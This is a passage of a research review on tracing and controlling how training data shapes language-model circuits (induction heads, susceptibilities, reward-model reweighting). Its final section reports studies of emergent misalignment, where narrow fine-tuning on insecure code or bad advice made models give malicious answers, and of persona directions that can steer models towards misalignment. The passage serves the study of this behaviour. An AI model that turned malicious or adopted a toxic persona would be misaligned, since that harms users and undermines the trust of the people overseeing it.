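Chen and colleagues deleted samples by setting the samples' gradients to zero, which leaves the order of the remaining data unchanged. For the induction head in the 160M model, they deleted 80,000 samples, or 9.8%. The paper describes the interventions as covering at most 10% of samples, but the repeated set for the 160M model was slightly larger. Control runs deleted or repeated the same number of random samples.

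Deleting the top-ranked samples delayed or weakened the induction head's emergence at all four sizes, while deleting random samples had a negligible effect. Repeating the top-ranked samples made the head emerge sooner than repeating random ones did. Previous-token heads responded in the same way, so the method isn't limited to heads that copy.

The models eventually reached similar head scores with or without the intervention. Chen and colleagues call the selected samples necessary and sufficient for the mechanism, which is too strong, because the heads also formed without them. In a lay summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they more accurately describe the result as control over how fast circuits emerge.

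Some further checks support the causal claim. Chen and colleagues ranked the samples with the induction probe but measured the main results with the prefix-matching score, so the interventions changed a measure that had played no part in selecting the data. In the 14M model, they also set the head's output to zero on a copying task and recorded how far the correct token's score fell. This measure put the training runs in the same order. The top-ranked samples overlapped heavily when they repeated the ranking with different random seeds.

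The most useful control addresses repetition. Copying is easier to learn from repetitive text, so MDA might just be a compute-intensive way to find repeated phrases. Chen and colleagues therefore added text that matched the selected samples in repeated pairs and triples of tokens, entropy, and source. The samples chosen by MDA had a larger effect than both this matched text and samples chosen with a probe of attention alone. The second comparison suggests that a text's effect depends on whether it trains the head to write the right token as well as to find it.

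These experiments test large groups of samples, so they validate the top tenth of the ranking but not the individual scores. They also don't show how much the curvature term contributes.

### What the influential texts look like

The highest-ranked samples for the 14M model include XML files with long encoded strings, code, LaTeX mathematics and rows of database records. One sample consists almost entirely of "Aczg" repeated. A filter for text quality would probably remove some of these samples.

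The earlier results on repeated token pairs help explain the ranking. After the first few tokens of the "Aczg" text, every token has occurred before and the same token always follows it, so the frequency and reliability that Aoyama and colleagues measured are both close to their maximum of 1. But they also found that repetition in otherwise random text was not enough. The junk may help a Pythia model only because the rest of its training data is natural language.

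Influence is concentrated, but not in just a handful of texts. Chen and colleagues analyzed only samples with positive scores and found that the top 10% account for up to half of the total influence of those samples. Samples with negative scores have a smaller combined influence.

The sample lists for the three strongest induction heads in the 14M model overlap heavily with each other but much less with the lists for three other heads. The estimated effects of samples chosen for one induction head were about ten times as large on the other induction heads as on most of the remaining heads. When Chen and colleagues deleted or repeated these samples, the other induction heads changed too. This makes it unlikely that MDA merely finds texts with large gradients for every head, and suggests that the same data supports the copying mechanism in whichever heads implement it.

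Chen and colleagues also masked a random 95% of the samples in the window, leaving about 51 of the 1,024 samples in each step, and the induction score still rose noticeably. This is less surprising given that Pythia models train with Adam, which rescales its steps so that the weights move a similar distance even when a smaller batch makes the direction noisier. The induction head can keep developing as long as most batches contain some text where copying helps prediction.

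Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, found that 31.7% of the tokens in their training data, which came from Pythia's training corpus, completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the same context. They trained a model with 1 billion weights and left those tokens out of the loss, a procedure they call HAPAX. After 5,000 steps, its accuracy at continuing a repeated random sequence was 13.3%, compared with 93.7% for ordinary training and 93.5% when they left out the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

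Removing the copyable tokens from every text impaired copying far more than deleting the most influential tenth of texts, although the two experiments used different models and measures. Wang and Murfet also suppressed the induction circuit almost completely by reweighting tokens. Induction heads may be better attributed to a kind of token found throughout the corpus than to a set of documents, even though some documents contain many more of these tokens.

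### Generating the data instead of finding it

If the influential texts matter because of their structure, artificial texts with the same structure should have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, to describe the patterns in the 2,000 top-ranked samples from the 14M model, ignoring subject matter, which produced about 900 distinct patterns. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a program to generate new text for each pattern, and Chen and colleagues added this text to the training data of all four models.

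| Model | Synthetic samples added | Head score without them | Head score with them | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12.3% |
| 31M | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 | 10.8% |
| 70M | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 | 15.8% |
| 160M | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 | 9.8% |

These scores come from the end of the training interval that Chen and colleagues studied. Given the convergence in the earlier experiments, the gains probably mean that the heads formed sooner, not that they ended up stronger.

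Patterns from the 160M model's own influential samples raised its score by only 2.6%, much less than patterns from the 14M model. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the same structures drive induction heads at every scale, so researchers can use a small model to choose data for a larger one. The transfer from small to large supports this, but the weak result for the 160M model's own patterns is harder to explain, since patterns that work at every scale should also have been found in its samples. Using a language model to extract the patterns may give variable results.

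When Chen and colleagues added up to 50,000 samples in the 14M model, synthetic text worked better than natural high-influence text, but natural text worked better at 100,000. They suggest that synthetic text has a limited set of patterns, so adding more eventually provides nothing new. In three Pythia models, the additions caused no detectable loss of performance on general text or factual recall.

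Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, found that a cruder intervention did worsen performance on ordinary text. They mixed in snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens, starting with a 50% chance of a snippet before each natural text and reducing it to zero over training. They used the same amount of computation for every model, so the snippets displaced natural text. Perplexity on ordinary text (lower is better) rose from 21.8 to 25.8 in a model with 130 million weights and from 14.1 to 14.9 in one with 1 billion.

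Chen and colleagues ranked training samples for models with more than 160 million weights but did not retrain those models. They applied MDA to the 1-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data. Scoring took 384 hours on A100 graphics processors for the larger version, compared with 47 for Pythia-160M. The top samples included alphabetical word lists, tables of months and values, and a list that repeats a product name with one letter changed each time. Many of these texts repeat a template instead of an exact string, so induction heads in larger models may respond to more abstract repetition. This interpretation rests on a few striking examples and has not been tested by retraining. The rankings for two SAE features in Pythia-70M, described earlier, are equally preliminary.

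### Effects that pass through other heads

A text that strengthens a previous-token head can help the induction head that depends on it without changing the induction head's own weights, but MDA's score omits this effect. If the single-weight head above also depended on one upstream weight, with a probe gradient of 4, a loss gradient of 1 and a curvature of 2, the upstream contribution would be $-4\times1/2=-2$. The score for the whole circuit would then be $1-2=-1$, meaning that a text MDA ranks as helpful would slow the circuit down.

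Chen and colleagues considered adding up scores along the whole path but decided against it because the total would mix effects on the two heads. That choice is reasonable for studying what shapes a particular head, but it means that a low MDA score isn't evidence that a text played no part in the circuit. Retraining includes the indirect effects, so the intervention results hold regardless of how the text acted.

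In larger models, a single head's induction score can be misleading. In the 14M model, the interventions changed individual heads' scores by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction. In the 160M model, one head's score fell by 0.26 while others rose, as if those heads had taken over its role. A researcher who tracked only the weakened head would have concluded that the data harmed copying. Measuring the model's copying ability as well as the scores of all its heads would avoid this mistake.

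### Did the heads improve in-context learning?

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads play a major part in in-context learning generally, beyond literal copying. To test this, Chen and colleagues measured in-context learning in the retrained models as the loss at the 500th token minus the average loss over the first 50 tokens. Data that strengthened the heads improved this score, and deleting that data made it worse. They call this direct causal evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning, but acknowledge that there may be hidden confounders.

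The experiment shows that the data affected both the heads and the score, but it can't show that the heads changed the score, because repetitive text also trains other parts of the model that benefit from repetition. One way to test this would be to disable the induction heads in each retrained model and see whether the difference in in-context learning disappears.

The score also largely measures copying. Later tokens have more earlier text to copy from, so a model that gets better at copying will improve its score even if it learns nothing else from context. In Şahin and colleagues' experiments, a similar measure jumped suddenly during ordinary training but got worse during HAPAX training. When they recomputed it using only text where copying could predict neither of the two tokens being compared, the jump disappeared and the two models were statistically indistinguishable.

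HAPAX models also kept the ability to learn tasks whose answers they can't copy, such as naming a country's capital after seeing five other country-capital pairs. Across 34 such tasks, average accuracy was 19.5% with HAPAX and 20.6% with ordinary training. When none of the examples in the prompt shared the correct answer, accuracy was 22.1% with HAPAX and 15.1% with ordinary training, so some of the ordinary model's success had come from copying answers in the prompt. The main comparison used one random seed per condition, and HAPAX left some weak induction heads in place, so the result doesn't prove that models can do these tasks without induction heads.

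Other work suggests the same. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words or concepts. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. Feucht and colleagues argue that the concept-level heads may matter more for in-context learning in general.

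Sabry and Belz found that training with repeated snippets produced slightly more active induction heads in models of 130 and 500 million weights, but didn't reliably improve learning from examples. At 1 billion weights, the model trained only on natural text did best on simple in-context tasks. Disabling the top 2% of induction heads in each layer lowered its performance on these tasks by 19.5%, compared with 14.5% for the model trained with repeated snippets. Training on copying can apparently add induction heads that the model doesn't rely on much.

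Taken with these results, the retraining experiments give good evidence that the selected data speeds up copying from context, but little evidence for the broader claim about in-context learning. Natural text selected by MDA could have different effects from random snippets, but showing that would require testing the retrained models on tasks that can't be solved by copying.

### Steady accumulation and critical windows

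Induction scores rise abruptly, but Chen and colleagues found that the influential samples and their influence scores were spread evenly over the window. They then replaced the high-influence samples in steps 1,400–1,500 of the 14M model with high-influence samples from earlier, middle or late parts of the window. All three replacements beat replacements with random samples by more than three standard errors. They conclude that induction heads form by steady accumulation, with a sudden transition once the model has seen enough suitable data.

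A simple model shows how a constant supply of data can produce a sudden change. Let $s$ be the strength of the head, between 0 and 1, and let $q$ be the amount of useful signal in each step of training. Suppose that

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=q\,s(1-s).$$

This gives the same S-shaped curve as the linear network that learned about animals. If $s$ starts at 0.001 and $q$ stays at 0.005, $s$ passes 0.1 at about step 940, 0.5 at step 1,380 and 0.9 at step 1,820. Removing the richest data lowers $q$ and delays the rise without changing the final level, as in the deletion experiments. However, doubling $q$ for any 200 earlier steps brings the halfway point forward by 200 steps.

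Timing did matter when Lee and colleagues put extra weight on induction tokens. Doing so early in training delayed or disrupted the induction heads, while doing so later sped up their formation. This is compatible with the even spread of influential samples. Pythia's corpus is shuffled, so texts of any given kind should arrive at a steady rate, and we would expect an even spread even if the model's response to those texts changed greatly during training.

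The replacement experiment doesn't test that response either, because it varied the source of the samples but always used them in the same 100 steps. It shows that suitable texts are interchangeable at a given point in training. Lee and colleagues instead used the same kind of token at different points.

Chen and colleagues also made all their additions shortly before or during the rise in the head's score, when Lee and colleagues' results would predict a benefit. One of Chen and colleagues' comparisons fits poorly with pure accumulation. Natural samples worked better when spread over steps 900–1,400 than when added all at once after step 900, even though the single burst gave the model the same data sooner. The model may have been more receptive later, or the burst may have disrupted other learning.

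The best explanation is therefore that suitable data arrives throughout training, but its effect depends on what the model has already learned. In the simple model, $q$ would have to change with the state of the network, and sometimes be negative to explain the early delays. The previous-token head plausibly explains some of this change, since an induction head has little to match against until the previous-token head works. In the 14M model, Chen and colleagues placed the previous-token head's formation in steps 0–1,199 and the induction head's in steps 1,000–1,999.

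Some uncertainty remains because Lee and colleagues reweighted single tokens, whereas Chen and colleagues added whole texts and used larger models. A direct test of how receptive the model is would add the same high-influence texts at many points from step 0 onwards, add random texts at the same points, and use several seeds for each.

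## Retraining experiments: choosing data from measured susceptibilities

Mechanistic data attribution starts with a known head and a probe designed for it. Susceptibilities instead let researchers measure how every head responds to many kinds of data and look for patterns. They can then calculate which change in the data should produce a desired change inside the model.

### How a component responds to a token

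Let $C$ be a component, usually one attention head. Let $\phi_C$ be the rise in the average loss $J$ when $C$'s weights move away from their trained values and all other weights stay fixed. The average of $\phi_C$ over the local posterior is closely related to the LLC of $C$ alone. The susceptibility of $C$ to a token $y$ in context $x$ is the rate at which this average changes as the training distribution shifts towards that token in that context.

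If a share $h$ of the distribution moves onto the token, the average loss becomes $J+h(\ell_{xy}-J)$, where $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on the token. Differentiating the posterior average at $h=0$, as in the derivation of the BIF, gives $-N\beta$ times a covariance. Dividing by $N\beta$ gives the definition used by Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*:

$$\chi^C_{xy}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy}-J\big).$$

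This is a BIF with $\phi_C$ as the chosen quantity, except that the weight added to one token comes from all the others.

Suppose three equally likely settings of a head's weights raise the average loss by 0, 0.1 and 0.2. If they raise the loss on one token by 0, 0.3 and 0.6, the covariance is 0.013 and the susceptibility is −0.013. Damaging the head raises the loss on this token more than average, so the head probably helps to predict it. If the same settings lower the loss on another token by 0, 0.1 and 0.2, its susceptibility is +0.013, and the head probably makes that token harder to predict. Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average susceptibility, then call negative values expression and positive values suppression. They found no simple relation between these signs and the direct effects on output scores that other researchers use to identify suppressing neurons.

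### Patterns in the matrix

Arrange the susceptibilities in a matrix $\chi$, with a row for each component and a column for each token in context. Its singular value decomposition is

$$\chi=\sum_\alpha\sigma_\alpha u_\alpha v_\alpha^\top.$$

Each $v_\alpha$ is a pattern across the data, each $u_\alpha$ is a pattern across the components, and $\sigma_\alpha$ is the strength of the link between them. Shifting the data along $v_\alpha$ changes the components' measurements along $u_\alpha$, in proportion to $\sigma_\alpha$.

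Baker and colleagues applied this analysis to the 3-million-parameter, two-layer transformer in which Hoogland and colleagues had found developmental stages. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several text collections and analysed the two layers, which have eight heads each, separately. The first component accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. All the heads moved together along it, and it mostly distinguished the ends of words from their beginnings.

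The second component contrasted induction patterns with word endings in the data and separated the induction circuit from the other heads in the model. All the circuit's previous-token, current-token and induction heads had one sign, and all the other heads had the opposite sign. Earlier work had identified the circuit independently, by disabling heads. There are 128 ways to divide a layer's eight heads into two groups, so a match in both layers is unlikely to be chance, and the same separation appeared in all four training runs. Baker and colleagues counted a repeated pair as an induction pattern only if the second token followed the first at most 5% of the time in general, which rules out common bigrams.

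The component explained only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, so the information about this circuit is in a small part of the signal. A third component was related to closing brackets, but it matched known bracket heads less clearly.

Wang and Murfet report that *Embryology of a Language Model*, a 2025 study of the same transformer, found that the second component's share of the variance rose as the induction circuit formed. During that period, the spread along the component widened considerably only for induction tokens. This timing supports the interpretation of the component, but it doesn't show which data caused the circuit to form.

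Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, looked for finer patterns in Pythia-14M. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, linked each token to others with similar susceptibilities, and searched for groups with many internal links and few links to tokens outside. They found 510 clusters, such as the words "True" and "False", commas in lists of email addresses, and opening brackets in mathematical functions. The same symbol could belong to several clusters. For example, an asterisk that meant multiplication was in a different cluster from one that marked emphasis in formatted text.

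Their explanation starts from a table of the probabilities of each next token in each context. They call the components of this table's singular value decomposition modes. They prove that, apart from a constant, a token's susceptibility is a weighted sum of the model's responses to the modes, with weights that depend only on the data. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore cluster together if the model has learned to respond to the shared pattern. Nobody can compute the full set of modes for natural text, so the link between a particular cluster and a mode remains a hypothesis.

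Half of the Pythia-14M clusters matched an SAE feature in Pythia-70M. This is useful agreement between two very different methods, although the features came from a larger model. A cluster could lack a match because the models differ, because the SAE's dictionary has a gap or because the cluster is poor. The clusters also stayed coherent when Gordon and colleagues measured them in models of up to 1.4 billion weights.

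### Inverting the matrix

Wang and Murfet's patterning method uses the matrix in the other direction. Let $dh$ be a small change in the weights given to the data and $d\mu$ the resulting change in the components' measurements. To first order, $d\mu=\chi\,dh$ up to a constant factor.

There are usually far more tokens than components, so many data changes would reach the same target. Patterning chooses the one with the smallest sum of squares. Minimising $\lVert dh\rVert^2$ subject to $\chi\,dh=d\mu$ gives $dh=\chi^\top k$ for some vector $k$. Substituting this into the constraint gives $\chi\chi^\top k=d\mu$. If the rows of $\chi$ are linearly independent, the solution is

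$$dh=\chi^\top(\chi\chi^\top)^{-1}d\mu=\sum_\alpha\frac{u_\alpha\cdot d\mu}{\sigma_\alpha}\,v_\alpha.$$

Take two measurements, two kinds of data and the matrix

$$\chi=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising both measurements by 1 requires raising the weight of each kind of data by 1/3. Lowering the first measurement by 1 and raising the second by 1 requires weight changes three times as large, a decrease of 1 for the first kind of data and an increase of 1 for the second, because both measurements respond to the data in similar ways.

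If the two entries of 1 were 1.9 instead, separating the measurements would take changes of 10. An error of 0.05 in estimating those entries would change the required size to 20 or 6.7. Real matrices have the same problem because one component dominates them. When Wang and Murfet analysed all 16 heads of the small language model together, the first component explained 95.8% of the variance and the second 2.2%. Moving the measurements along the second component therefore takes a data change about 6.5 times as large as the same movement along the first.

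### Strengthening and suppressing the induction circuit

If the target is $u_2$, the formula reduces to reweighting tokens along $v_2$. Wang and Murfet computed each training token's position on the second component and multiplied the token's loss by a weight based on that position. Tokens at −2 or below, which were strongly associated with induction, had a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the run. Tokens above 0 kept a weight of 1, and those in between had intermediate weights, such as 2.5 for a token at −1 in the runs where tokens at −2 or below had a weight of 4.

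They trained four models from scratch for each setting, for up to about 20,000 steps. With a weight of 0, almost no induction heads formed, and the susceptibilities to induction patterns were about a tenth of their normal size. With weights of 2 and 4, the heads formed earlier and had higher prefix-matching scores. Ordinary models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with a weight of 4 often had three.

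Suppressing induction also changed the heads' susceptibilities to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words. All three kinds of reweighting gave a higher loss on the original data than ordinary training did. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model once.

These results show that the chosen tokens affect the circuit, but not that finding them requires susceptibilities. HAPAX suppressed most literal copying just by ignoring tokens that complete a repeated pair. Comparing susceptibility-based selection with that rule, at the same total weight, would show how much the measurements add. They may have an advantage when nobody knows in advance what kind of token to look for.

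When Chen and colleagues deleted influential samples, many repeated pairs remained in the text, and induction heads were delayed but still formed. In the simple growth model from the previous section, halving the useful signal moves the halfway point from about step 1,380 to 2,760. Removing 95% of it moves the halfway point to about step 27,600, which is after Wang and Murfet's runs ended. The amount of signal left could therefore fully explain the difference between the two results, and the suppressed circuit might have formed in a longer run.

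Constant extra weight also made the circuit form sooner, although Lee and colleagues found that a short early burst could delay it. The results may differ because constant weighting continued into the later period, when the model responded well to induction data. The different rules for choosing tokens may also have mattered.

### Choosing between two rules for parentheses

Wang and Murfet also tried to control which of two algorithms a model learns. They used a task from a 2025 study by Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, in which transformers classify sequences of up to 40 parentheses as correctly nested or not. The training data leave out sequences like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order. A model can therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting. Accuracy on the omitted sequences is near 1 for a model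 that checks nesting and near 0 for one that counts.

Both rules achieve the same training loss, so Bayesian theory predicts a preference for the one with the lower LLC. Here the matrix has only two rows, containing the effects of each training sample on the LLC of the nesting solution, $\chi^N$, and of the counting solution, $\chi^{E}$. To favour nesting, the target is to lower the first LLC by $\epsilon$ and raise the second by $\epsilon$. Write $a$ and $c$ for the squared lengths of the two rows and $b$ for their dot product. The formula becomes

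$$dh=\frac{\epsilon}{ac-b^2}\Big[(a+b)\chi^{E}-(b+c)\chi^N\Big].$$

If the rows have equal length, this is $\epsilon(\chi^E-\chi^N)/(a-b)$, so each sample's weight should change in proportion to the difference between its two susceptibilities. For example, the rows of the two-by-two matrix above both have squared length 5 and their dot product is 4, so with $\epsilon=1$ the formula gives changes of −1 and +1, as before.

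To find samples with large gaps, Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 training sequences in 30 models. They compared the averages in the three models that relied most on nesting with those in the three that relied most on counting. One extreme contained "almost nested" sequences, which would be correctly nested without two extra closing parentheses at the end. The other included "almost equal" sequences, whose numbers of opening and closing parentheses differed by two and which tended to have more closing than opening parentheses partway through. Some correctly nested sequences had equally extreme gaps in the same direction, but Wang and Murfet excluded them because they were hard to interpret.

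They generated more sequences of each kind and used them to replace some of the 100,000 incorrect sequences in the training set. They trained 100 models on each dataset, using 10 random seeds and 10 data orders.

| Training data | Predicted effect on LLC | Measured effect on LLC | Mean accuracy on omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| With "almost nested" sequences | Rises for nesting | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
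| With "almost equal" sequences | Rises for counting | Fell for both, mostly for nesting | 0.497 |

All 100 models trained with the "almost nested" sequences learned to count. This is strong evidence that data can determine which algorithm forms, even when both algorithms classify every added example the same way. As in Qin and colleagues' grammar experiments, the examples that caused this were not the kind used in the test.

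The "almost equal" data moved the models in the predicted direction, but did so by making nesting simpler instead of making counting more complex, which was the predicted effect. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data may have been too large for a linear approximation. They had removed 67,100 of the 100,000 incorrect sequences and added four copies of about 19,000 generated ones.

A linear prediction can be right for a small change and have the wrong sign for a large one. For example, if adding a share $x$ of new data changes an LLC by $2x-10x^2$, the LLC rises by 0.019 at $x=0.01$ but falls by 0.3 at $x=0.3$. The generated sequences might also explain the wrong prediction, if the features used to generate them were not the ones that had caused the high susceptibilities. Adding the sequences in increasing amounts would help to separate these explanations. If the LLC of counting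 fell even with a very small addition, nonlinearity would not be the cause.

For now, the experiment is better evidence that susceptibilities can help select useful data than that they can predict its effects inside a model. The theory would have looked more accurate than it was if the experiment had checked only which rule the models learned.

### A larger model

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion weights, based on Gemma 2. Reward models learn to score responses from pairs in which one was preferred to the other, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. Reward models often favour long or heavily formatted responses, regardless of quality.

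This experiment measured losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard parts of the RM-Bench benchmark. In the Easy part, the better response has the more elaborate style, and in the Hard part, the worse response does. The main target was to raise the Easy loss and lower the other two, with most of the change in Easy and Hard. A second target used fifteen measurements, which split the three parts by subject. Wang and colleagues computed a weight for each of 74,508 training pairs and retrained the model with five seeds for each target.

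| Target | Easy accuracy | Normal accuracy | Hard accuracy | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reweighting | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Three measurements | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen measurements | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

With three measurements, Easy accuracy fell about as much as Hard accuracy rose, so the model relied less on style but did not get better at judging content. Reweighting by length alone did far worse. Wang and colleagues consulted a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, when choosing their targets, so it is not a fully independent test.

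The weights also helped explain why Easy accuracy on harmless requests that sounded dangerous fell by 44.1 percentage points with the three-measurement target. Wang and colleagues suspected 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. The method had reduced these pairs to an average weight of 0.27. Setting their weights back to 1 and retraining cut the fall to 13.3 points, without reducing the gain on Hard. This confirmed that down-weighting this small group of examples had caused most of the fall.

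The same weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and by 13.6 in one with 27 billion, but by only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B. Computing the weights took about 2,000 hours on B200 graphics processors, so reusing them within a model family saves substantial compute.

The intervention was again far too large for the theory to guarantee its effects. The intended changes in loss were about as large as the losses themselves, and 5.3% of the weights became negative. Wang and colleagues handled the negative weights by swapping the preferred and rejected responses. They conclude that the linear calculation gives a useful direction, but the step size has to be tuned. They also note that inverting a good estimate of the matrix may not give a good estimate of its inverse. A small stabilising term would address this, but they did not test one.

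The experiment targeted benchmark losses, so it doesn't show which internal mechanism changed. Little evidence connects geometric measurements to known circuits in models of this size. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, compared the two in Pythia-1B, using a bracket-matching circuit that they had identified through interventions. Changes in the curvature around a component between successive checkpoints had a median partial rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in its causal effect. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model.

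Ji and colleagues also found that the usual LLC sampler, with standard localisation, moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When they strengthened the localisation enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only the localisation and contained almost no information about the loss.

Susceptibilities depend on the same kind of sampling, although Ji and colleagues did not test them or the reward model. If the localisation dominated there too, a susceptibility would be roughly a dot product of gradients. Reweighting could still work, since gradient products alone can predict some effects of data, but its success would then be weak evidence about the geometry the theory describes.

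## Fine-tuning studies: predicting and controlling what data will teach

Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset, allows a measurement that takes much less compute than the susceptibilities patterning requires. Because a trained model already represents many character traits as directions in its activations, researchers can check whether a dataset's responses lie further along such a direction than the model's own responses.

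### Scoring data along a trait's direction

Chen, Arditi and colleagues developed this approach in *Persona Vectors* (2025). To find a direction for flattery, one collects responses that flatter the user and responses that don't, runs the model on both sets, averages one layer's activations over each set, and subtracts one average from the other. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) describe two uses of these vectors in training: steering the model while it trains, and screening data by a score called the projection difference.

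The score compares the dataset's responses with the model's own responses to the same prompts. Suppose activations have only two dimensions, flattering responses average (5, 3) and neutral ones average (2, −1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by the length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The projection of a response is its dot product with this direction.

| Dataset | Average of its responses | Average of the model's own | Projections | Projection difference |
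|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 2) | (3, 1) | 4.0 and 2.6 | 1.4 |
| B | (3, 3) | (3, 2.75) | 4.2 and 4.0 | 0.2 |
| C | (7, −2) | (3, 1) | 2.6 and 2.6 | 0 |

Dataset B contains the most flattery, but the model already flatters almost as much on those prompts, so training on B should increase its flattery only slightly. Training on A should increase it more. The responses in C differ most from the model's own, but the difference is at a right angle to the flattery direction. Training on C may therefore change the model a lot in ways this score would not detect.

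Subtracting averages also picks up any other difference between the two sets of responses, such as their subject or length. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) avoids this by keeping the response fixed. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B on the same text twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Nadaf did this for four unrelated subjects and kept four directions for each. The resulting subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random ones, so the model represents recklessness similarly whether the subject is code or sport.

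These directions form before fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tracked the directions for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour, and found that they stayed useful for steering across checkpoints and later training stages. The paper does not identify which pretraining data produced them. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi, 2026) uses directions of this kind as targets for influence scores.

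### Narrow data and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this broad misbehaviour from narrow fine-tuning data emergent misalignment. According to Nadaf, the model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the requests asked for the same kind of code as teaching material on security, so it depends on what the code implies about its author.

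Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same result with incorrect advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, they trained an SAE on its middle layer and compared each feature's average activation before and after fine-tuning, using 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers. They then took the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose average activation had risen most, and steered the model with each one by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations.

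The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature, which activates most on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, including malicious ones. Strengthening such a character makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more likely and so lowers the loss, but it also strengthens the character's other behaviours.

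Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice made 17–35% of answers misaligned, and steering with a single feature raised the rate to 62% in one model. How much a feature rose during fine-tuning didn't predict how well it worked for steering. Comparing activations before and after training can therefore identify candidate features, but researchers still have to intervene on them to find out which ones affect behavior.

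One direction, or even a small subspace, accounts for only part of the behaviour. When Nadaf removed the recklessness subspace from a misaligned model as it generated answers, misalignment fell by 36%.

### Predicting the change

Internal measurements can reveal a change before it appears in behaviour. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. With only 5% bad examples, the toxic persona feature's activation had already risen substantially, while the measured rate of misalignment was zero. This is good evidence for monitoring a model during training, but the measurement required fine-tuning the model first and knowing which feature to look at.

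Nadaf tried to predict from the first step of fine-tuning how far a model's preference for misaligned answers over aligned ones would move. The method takes the dot product of the direction in which that step moves the weights and the gradient of the preference. Across test questions, the result had a correlation of 0.77–0.80 with how far the preference moved over up to 375 steps. Most of that correlation came from some questions being easier to shift than others, whatever the data. The measure also pointed towards misalignment more strongly for an ordinary chat dataset than for insecure code, so it would be a poor way to tell which of two unrelated datasets is more likely to cause misalignment.

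Drake and Eberstadt asked instead whether moving along the misalignment direction would lower the training loss. In fully fine-tuned models, this measure ranked four datasets in exactly the order of the misalignment they caused. A random ranking would match that order about 4% of the time.

Drake and Eberstadt's other experiments raise a problem for any score that depends only on the data and the starting model. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, and with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. With LoRA, 3.4% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. Projection difference would be the same in both cases. They think that a method with little capacity uses the existing malicious character as a shortcut, while full fine-tuning can build a separate mechanism for writing insecure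 code. Full fine-tuning isn't a general remedy, because it did cause broad misalignment when the data was bad medical advice.

*From Data to Behavior* (2026) and *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) also try to predict unintended behaviour before training. *Alignment Forecasting* provides a benchmark built around datasets of 1,000 examples. Filtering data based on its forecasts often reduced misalignment on multiple-choice questions, but the benefit was unclear when the models wrote their own answers.

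### Steering towards the trait, or removing it

One surprising way to control what a model learns is to push it towards an unwanted trait during training. Suppose the model starts with a trait strength of 0 and the data would raise it to 3. If the researcher adds $s$ during training, the weights learn only $w = 3 - s$, and this is the strength that remains when the researcher removes $s$.

| Added during training | Learned by the weights | Trait after steering stops |
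|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| +3 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 6 | 6 |

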